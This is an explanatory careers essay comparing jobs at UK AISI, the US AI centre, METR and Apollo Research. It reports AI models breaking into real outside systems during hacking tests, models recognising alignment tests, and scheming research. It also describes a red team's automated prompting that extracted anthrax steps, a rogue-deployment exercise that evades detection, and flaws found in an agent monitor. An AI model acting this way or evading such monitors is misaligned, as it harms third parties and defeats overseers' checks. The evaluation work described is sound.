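# Careers at Government AI Institutes and at Independent Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research

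## The four employers and the work they offer

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on their own products. A few outside bodies also run them, so people who want to do this work without joining a developer can work for a government institute or an independent evaluator. The government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known independent evaluators, which are separate from both government and the developers. None of these four organisations existed before 2022, and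 each has since changed its name, its legal form or its parent body.

### How a test runs

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and testers want to know whether it could help someone break into a company's network.

All four employers need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. *Careers at CAISSI*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, describes the American arrangement as voluntary too. METR and Apollo are private bodies and can only ask. All four seek pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. They need no such permission for models whose makers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,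 and the US centre has assessed several Chinese models of this kind. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access close to an employee's. Apollo described a pilot of this arrangement with OpenAI in November 2026, in which six evaluators worked across training, testing and internal use for four months. The post is listed beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024).

Someone then has to build the tasks. A written quiz about hacking is easy to write, but it shows little about what an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself over many steps) could do in practice. UK AISI therefore uses a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. People who write biology and chemistry tasks need to know what a dangerous answer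 looks like. The think tank IFP expects the US centre to write many of those tasks with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security. To test how a model behaves, evaluators design situations to put it in. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes suites that range from simple spot checks to fully realistic scenarios.

Much of the testing is automated. The Star describes four testers at UK AISI trying to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused their plain requests, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This was a test of safeguards, and the people who run such tests are called a "red team" because they play the attacker. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

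The hard part is deciding what a result means. A model that completes the network attack without cheating has shown that it can, but testers learn much less from a failure, because the fault may lie in their setup. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and chances to retry, so evaluators have to try different versions to find the one that brings out the most ability. They then comb through what IFP describes as hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it brute-forced a solution or failed because the question itself was broken. UK AISI also warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, and that nobody should interpret a cyber result without knowing the computing budget behind it, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*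 (2026) reports.

A more serious problem with tests of behaviour is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research finds that models appear more aligned, meaning closer to what their makers intended, when they reason about being overseen. A clean result might therefore mean that the model behaves well, or only that it recognised the test. Apollo treats how to reliably tell the two apart as an open question.

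The findings usually go to the developer first. UK AISI's red team shares the weaknesses it finds with the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Some results also go to Britain's national security agencies. The US centre's Frontier Assessment team writes reports, briefings and memos for American officials.

The four employers differ in how much they publish. UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, but shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. In June 2026 the US administration stopped its centre, CAISI, from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The ban may have been partial or temporary, since NIST's publication list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Publishing is central to METR's work, and its stated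 mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about AI capabilities and risks. Apollo also publishes research, alongside the evaluations it runs in partnership with developers.

### The four organisations

**UK AISI** grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast their systems were improving. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year, and Sunak launched its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit in November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on security risks (techUK, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap that department and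 move AI policy and engagement with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The institute's website footer still named the old department at the end of November, when de Zoete and Burnikell wrote as its directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

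Among the four employers, the institute has the most funding of those for which figures exist. AISI's *About* lists £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams, so the New York Times report's figure of "roughly 100 employees" is probably too low for the whole institute. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state how many years the money covers. The main office is in central London, and AISI's *Careers* also offers desks in government buildings in six other cities and towns, including Bristol and Edinburgh. The institute's research covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the strength of safeguards, AI systems that evade control, persuasion of the public, and how society might cope with disruption from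 AI.

**CAISSI** is on its third name. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis towards national security and foreign AI, a change NIST (2025) announced to its staff. By autumn 2026 it had its present name, which reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It formally reports to the director of NIST, within the Commerce Department, but it has no permanent leader, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House as well.

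The American centre's budget is small. In November, the Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Transformer had earlier put UK AISI's funding, £66 million or roughly $88 million, at almost six times the American centre's. The ratios differ because the AP counted only the yearly appropriation, while Transformer also counted half of a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million. Either way, the centre has far less than the $84 million a year that IFP estimated all its assigned work would cost. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million. NIST's careers page gives no headcount, but Transformer's comparison, in which the UK institute has more than three times the staff, suggests a few dozen people.

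Staff at the US centre work in Washington and downtown San Francisco, in six small teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a narrower official remit than the British one. The remit favours "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also includes assessing rival countries' systems and whether they contain backdoors.

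**METR**, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act in line with human interests. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to form the team, which was called ARC Evals until it became independent in December 2023, according to the Wikipedia article mirrored at PrivacyTools. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, sat on METR's board and advised it, as METR's *Paul Christiano* records, before cutting his ties. He is now head of AI safety at the US centre, so people can move between the independent evaluators and the government institutes.

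METR remains a nonprofit, funded almost entirely by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Its donors include UK AISI, and it has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. Its website doesn't state an annual budget. In November 2026, its staff list had 27 technical and six operations people, plus leadership and policy staff. The only source for its office location is a business directory, DirJournal's *METR* (2026), which lists Berkeley, California. METR focuses on loss of control, the risk that developers build systems they can no longer direct or stop. According to METR's *Careers*, its staff measure what AI systems can do on their own, study whether the systems can evade monitoring, and publish risk assessments.

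**Apollo Research** began in London in mid-2023 with a focus on scheming, its term for an AI system covertly pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024. Apollo Research's *About* claims that the company published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme in situations that encourage it. The company answers to a board of directors and, since becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter) in 2026, also to investors. Apollo Research (2026) expects philanthropy to keep funding its governance work and part of its research, but gives no annual budget. A 2026 job advert from the company put the London team at about 35 people. In May, the new San Francisco office had three people and aimed to have at least ten by the end of the year, and a Washington office was due to open in June.

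Apollo Research used to put evaluations first but now ranks them second, behind what it calls the science of scheming, the study of how scheming arises in training and whether future models will do more of it. A separate monitoring team builds and sells software that monitors coding agents. Apollo still tests frontier models, but a new recruit could easily spend the year on other work.

### The kinds of job

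Research scientists decide what to measure and what would count as evidence, while research engineers build the test environments and the infrastructure that runs them. In organisations this small, the two roles overlap. METR uses the single title "technical staff" for both, and Apollo uses "member of technical staff" in the same way. Apollo sometimes advertises the roles separately. One advert was for an "evals engineer" who would run a campaign of tests on major developers' models every couple of weeks.

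Domain experts bring knowledge that most machine-learning people lack, such as how pathogens work or how intruders move through a network. The government institutes have the most obvious roles for them, because both run dedicated cyber and chemical-biological teams. Policy and partnerships staff negotiate access with developers, draft guidance and explain results to officials. Operations staff handle recruitment, finance, security and office systems.

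The table shows which employers do each kind of work, whether or not they have a post open today. It draws on the careers and staff pages above, on AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* and on Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*.

| Kind of job | UK AISI | CAISSI | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Yes, in teams by risk | Yes, including measurement scientists | Yes, as technical staff | Yes |
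| Research or software engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes, as technical staff | Yes, including product engineers |
| Domain expert | Cyber, chemical-biological, national security | Cyber, biosecurity | Mentions "specialist partners" apart from staff | National security hiring planned for late 2026 |
| Policy and partnerships | Policy analysts | Partnerships team | Policy staff | Governance team |
| Operations | Yes | No separate team on its careers page | Yes | Yes |

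People who favour the government institutes argue that testers do the most good there because they work close to officials who can act on their findings, and can draw on public money and the security services' knowledge. Those who favour the independent evaluators argue that it matters more that no minister or developer decides which questions testers ask or which answers they publish.

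## The case for working in a government institute

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining UK AISI in April 2024, where he became chief scientist. He argued for government work in *Why I joined AISI*, written during his first year, and again in *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 when he was about to leave for family reasons. Both pieces are also recruitment pitches. The first ends by asking readers to apply, and in the second Irving invites experienced research directors to take over his job and mentions that he will stay on as an adviser. His praise, including that this is his favourite job so far, therefore deserves some scepticism, but readers can judge his reasoning on its merits.

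### Irving's argument

Irving is hopeful that many approaches to AI safety could work in principle, but each still has to reach a major theoretical or experimental milestone before anyone can rely on it, and progress has been slow compared with the pace of AI improvement. It is therefore valuable to expose the risks and unknowns so that governments and the public can make informed decisions. Developers are badly placed to do this because the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution, even though Irving thinks most people at AI companies mean well. A government isn't competing with these companies and can help them coordinate on safer choices.

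Irving's other reason is that he thinks one more researcher makes the most difference in technical work close to policy. All of AI safety is short of people, he argues, but this work is shorter still, especially of senior researchers. He talked the decision over with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. His claim is only about where additional researchers should go, since he thinks it would be bad if every technical safety researcher moved towards policy. He had also grown uneasy about safety work inside the companies, because it can speed up AI in general as well as make it safer.

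In 2024, though, Irving was choosing between the government and a developer. Much of what he wrote then counts against working at OpenAI or DeepMind but has little bearing on METR or Apollo, whose staff also work on risk without building frontier models. By 2026 he was more favourable to independent organisations. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls his old belief that most safety research belonged inside the developers "a bad take". He now thinks that safety teams at the companies tend to cluster around a narrow set of strategies, and that outside organisations might find the ones that work. He adds that some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside government, and some simply because the institute is a talented, independent research group.

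A talented group could do some of that work outside government. The case for working in a government institute has to rest on what outside groups can't easily get: the standing to bring developers and other states together, officials who listen, and the kinds of access that come with being part of the state.

### Access to models and to secrets

The American centre has published the outline of its access to companies' models. It signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the centre had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release and again afterwards,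 and do other research with the companies.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a public chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, a tester learns only that the safeguards worked that time. Without the safeguards, the tester can find out how much the model could help an attacker who got round them.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where staff could build tasks around secret knowledge of weapons or of a hostile state's hacking methods. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part, and specialists from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. An independent evaluator can negotiate with a developer for access to a model without safeguards, but it can't grant its own staff security clearances.

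By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a lot of practice for such a small staff. The number is weaker evidence that the evaluations changed anything, because NIST doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after, and it mentions "voluntary product improvements" without naming one.

British ministers have described their institute's access in more general terms. Computer Weekly reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has spoken of working directly with developers to test leading systems and fix weaknesses before wide use. In October 2026 Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*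 (2026). The mention of the US government suggests that British access to American models depends partly on relations between the two countries. Narayan did not mention reduced safeguards or classified testing in either statement.

Government testers still see less than a developer's own staff do. *Reflections on AISI* acknowledges that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the most capable models' internals or full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

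### What officials have done with the work

How the institute studies a risk depends on how far developers accept that the risk is real. Where they agree on the threat and have built defences, as with safeguards against biological misuse, the institute's researchers can attack those defences. Loss of control is harder to study because people disagree about whether it is plausible. When the institute began research on AI control, meaning ways to contain a model that might be working against its operators, no developer had any defences to attack, so one team of researchers had to simulate them while another tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of their own. Irving doesn't credit the institute with that change, but government researchers were working on the threat before the companies had built anything to test.

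Senior researchers are also likely to spend much of their time advising. Irving at first spent roughly 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). By the end, he spent 20% of it on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. Some of his favourite moments were meetings where machine-learning researchers, civil servants and lawyers worked out how the government should engage with AI.

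Irving's first concrete example of influence is the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made around a summit in South Korea in May 2024. Within days of his arrival, the government wanted his input on the wording to make sure the technical details were right. He then travelled to Seoul with the British delegation. It is hard to imagine a developer or an outside group offering a new recruit such quick access. His influence was limited, though, because the promises were voluntary and he describes getting the details right, not deciding what companies should have to promise.

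The other example is the institute's findings on Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. Irving writes that the British government, other governments and outsiders all picked up the results widely, but he names no decision that followed from them. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials by May 2026, but doesn't link those talks to the British tests. Irving also says that much more happens behind the scenes, which may well be true, but an applicant has to take his word for it.

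The jobs the institute's leaders have held are better evidence of access. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung helped shape government policy on advanced AI across public services, national security and economic growth. When she gave up those full-time posts for personal reasons, she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce. Two months later the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day.

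Government policy also shows signs of the institute's research interests. In October the government announced that it would explore using its cyber security legislation to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The Cabinet Office also described work with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents caused by AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The institute studies loss of control, so its staff probably contributed to the policy, although the announcement doesn't link it to any particular finding.

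### Neither institute can compel a developer

In late 2026, neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or hold back a release. Closeness to officials would matter more if those officials had that power.

In the United States, leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the new centre. CAISI has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before deployment. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order asks developers to submit new models for review but doesn't require them to. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

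Britain is closer to legislating, though not through a dedicated AI law. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but had not done so when the Centre for the Governance of AI published *From Turing to Tomorrow* in 2025. In September 2026 members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, an idea discussed in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A month later, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

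Ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. On 19 October they tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Industry consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would come later.

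Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refuse. The power would reach these companies through the essential services that use their models. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both count as a critical supplier. The two accounts may be compatible, because a loosely worded power can still be used narrowly, depending on rules that ministers have yet to write.

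The bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, four days after the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on Smith's reading, the new powers would belong to the government. The institute's staff would be an obvious choice to do the testing, but that is a guess about how ministers would use the law.

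Compulsion could also reduce Britain's access to AI models. Smith points out that the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese developers. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Companies that now share unreleased models out of goodwill might share less if they expected the testers to become inspectors.

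For now, ministers can only ask developers to act safely, as Narayan did in October when telling them "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This doesn't refute Irving's argument, because he wants governments to help rivals agree on safer actions, and voluntary promises can achieve some of that. But his argument is weakest in the case that worries him most, when a developer under pressure from competitors has a strong reason to refuse.

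### Political control

The main objection to government work is that politicians can silence or redirect the people who do it. Events at the American centre in 2026 strengthen this objection considerably.

In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over and signed the centre's new agreements in May, but Stanciuc reports that Fall resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its model assessments. Of these problems, the halt in publishing may hurt researchers most directly, since nobody outside government can read, check or build on unpublished work.

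Control has meanwhile moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that, around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The two former government officials who described the centre's informal reporting line to the Associated Press insisted on anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests a less cheerful picture of working in a government institute than Irving's.

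Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of a changed result, but outsiders would find it very hard to spot one while the centre withholds its assessments. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes instead for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who can set policy in the public's interest.

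Supporters of the new arrangement reply that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. This is a version of Irving's own argument. If testers are valuable because they can reach decision makers, they should be more valuable when they work beside them.

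The reply is more convincing on prominence than on money. In November the centre still had its small yearly allocation, and the larger sum in the president's budget is only a request. The centre's prominence may not last either. In October Trump assigned Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, so the officials who matter most to the centre could change again. If a tester's findings reach only the White House, their effect depends entirely on whether the people there want to act on them.

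British politicians are just as close to their institute. The reorganisation that moved it to the Cabinet Office also created the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) tasks the new body with driving the government's whole AI strategy and unlocking AI's benefits for growth. Findings that a popular new model is dangerous could be unwelcome in that office. Leung's double role gave the institute excellent access to the prime minister, but it also made one of the institute's technical leaders part of the government that such findings might embarrass.

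Yet the British record is much calmer. The institute has worked under three prime ministers and still publishes, if selectively. Leung and Irving both gave personal reasons for stepping back, and both kept advisory roles. *Reflections on AISI* says bureaucratic friction has eased in many ways, because teams that use their freedom to produce results tend to get more. But this freedom depends on officials' continued approval. A future prime minister who disliked the institute's results could probably restrict it as quickly as Burnham moved it.

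## The case for working at an independent evaluator

METR and Apollo Research don't answer to ministers, so no official can stop them from publishing the way the Trump administration stopped CAISI. But they depend on the developers, who can refuse them access. The case for joining either one holds only if depending on developers does less damage than answering to ministers.

In *A starter guide for Evals*, Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that evaluations help the public, companies and lawmakers make better-informed decisions, though they can't make a system safe by themselves. That argument also applies to government testing. METR's staff make a more distinctive argument about who gets to see the evidence.

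### Choosing the questions and publishing the answers

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss of control is too young for much of the "verifying" and "auditing" that people now propose. She says developers' safety claims are too vague for an outsider to cleanly confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists instead, by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

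Publishing lets rival developers learn safety methods from one another, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. It also involves scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster development. And it lets outsiders check the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to pick a friendly one unnoticed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows the kind of question an independent group can pursue. It examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without their operators' permission or knowledge. Wiblin, introducing an interview about the project for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His job was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude,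 Anthropic's model, and work out how to set up a rogue deployment without getting caught.

The American centre also has agreements with several developers, but METR is unusual in having published the results of its work with four at once. The companies still kept some control. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could be published.

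Developers can also stop an evaluator from investigating a question. During a later project at Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

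In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

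Their best guess was that Anthropic had judged the level of risk correctly. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This agreement is uncomfortable because each new generation of models is more capable than the last.

The reviewers thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to confidently rule out misalignment. They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

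Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. So METR will publish criticism, and Anthropic will tolerate at least some of it. It is harder to say what would have happened if METR had judged the risk to be high, because Anthropic would then have had far more reason to use its veto.

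METR has published other findings that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

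### What developers have done with the work

METR is best known for its work on frontier safety policies and its "time horizon" graph. In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. According to its careers page, METR helped propose these policies. Most major developers now have one. The graph shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Wiblin calls it "the single most watched measure of AI progress", although many people may follow it without changing what they do.

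A more convincing example is a mistake that Anthropic caught in its own records. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff realised that the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR contributed to this discovery only by being an outside organisation that was going to review the transcripts.

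METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified the repairs.

Apollo's results appear in the system cards that developers issue with new models. OpenAI asked Apollo to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the drop might mean the model was less aware of the test, or that its awareness was only "less visible to evaluators". It is useful for a company to publish such a warning with its own model, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI changed or delayed the model.

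Independent evaluators can reach politicians too. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee about recent incidents involving AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Hobbhahn also testified in the Senate, about scheming. Neither had the kind of access to a minister that Jade Leung had at UK AISI, but Painter's testimony is public.

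### Access by permission

METR and Apollo have no state behind them, so they get only the access a developer agrees to give. Outside testers may have no time with a model before its release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. The material they see also varies, even at a single company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other private evidence, including interviews with staff, but a year later Jurkovic and colleagues had only a document.

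METR had much more access to Anthropic for its study of how fast the company's research was speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, up to the end of October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

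METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, and the redactions may even be good for safety. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had happened and whether they mattered to its findings. Cotra hopes readers will be able to form their own views from the evidence, but here they couldn't check most of the reasoning and mostly had to trust METR's views.

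Anthropic widened METR's access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. The publication terms also improved. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can't veto this team's conclusions but can still require some redactions.

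If a developer refuses access, an evaluator can do little more than test publicly available models and tell people about the refusal. METR acknowledges that even its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. But refusing became more awkward in the autumn of 2026, after companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

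Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, thinks such pledges are worth very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about the authority, and the comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. But METR can be useful without being able to stop anything, as the fourth break-in shows.

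### Apollo's argument for getting inside earlier

Apollo Research thinks outside testing usually comes too late, when a developer has finished a model and is about to release it. In September 2026 it argued that such tests could not have caught that year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers also use new models internally before release, so an agent could do damage before outsiders test it.

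Late tests are also less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested, which is why Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should be able to examine more than a model's outputs.

Apollo's solution is to have embedded evaluators test specific safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six such claims about the software that monitors a developer's internal agents, including that it runs everywhere the agents work and that it would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Apollo's first attempt at this approach is a pilot with OpenAI.

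Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. But it argues that spotting scheming takes a different kind of expertise, which one outside group can build up and use at several companies. This approach only works if outside review of training becomes normal across the industry. Apollo suggests protecting developers' trade secrets by having the reviewer look at sensitive material and report only the conclusion.

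This is almost the opposite of what Cotra wants. Developers would accept Apollo's version more readily, and it could give evaluators access they wouldn't otherwise get. But the public would have to take the evaluator's word for the result. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, but outsiders can't repeat a test they can't see.

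### How this compares with government access

| | Government institutes | METR and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Developers' consent | Developers' consent |
| Deepest access described | Unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed | Employee-like access inside Anthropic (METR); a four-month pilot inside OpenAI (Apollo) |
| Classified knowledge | Yes, in the US centre's agreements | No independent power to grant clearances |
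| Who can hold back findings | Officials and ministers | Developers, mainly through redactions |

Government institutes have better access for work on weapons and hacking, where testers may need secret knowledge and a model that won't refuse. For loss of control, METR and Apollo probably now have better access to the evidence, which lies in training, internal monitoring and transcripts of recent agent activity. This advantage is very new and depends on two companies, either of which could end it.

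UK AISI also studies loss of control. It tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. Apollo hopes to get round this problem from the inside. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that none of METR, Apollo and the American centre had enough time or access to test models rigorously.

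### Who pays

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic paid nothing for the eleven-week study, but it did supply free tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

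Operational independence is harder, because METR relies on Anthropic for access and its team there now uses the company's equipment. Losing access could hurt METR more than losing a donor.

METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. One team member on the eleven-week study had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was sensible, but the same people will probably keep applying to both evaluators and AI companies, because so few have the skills.

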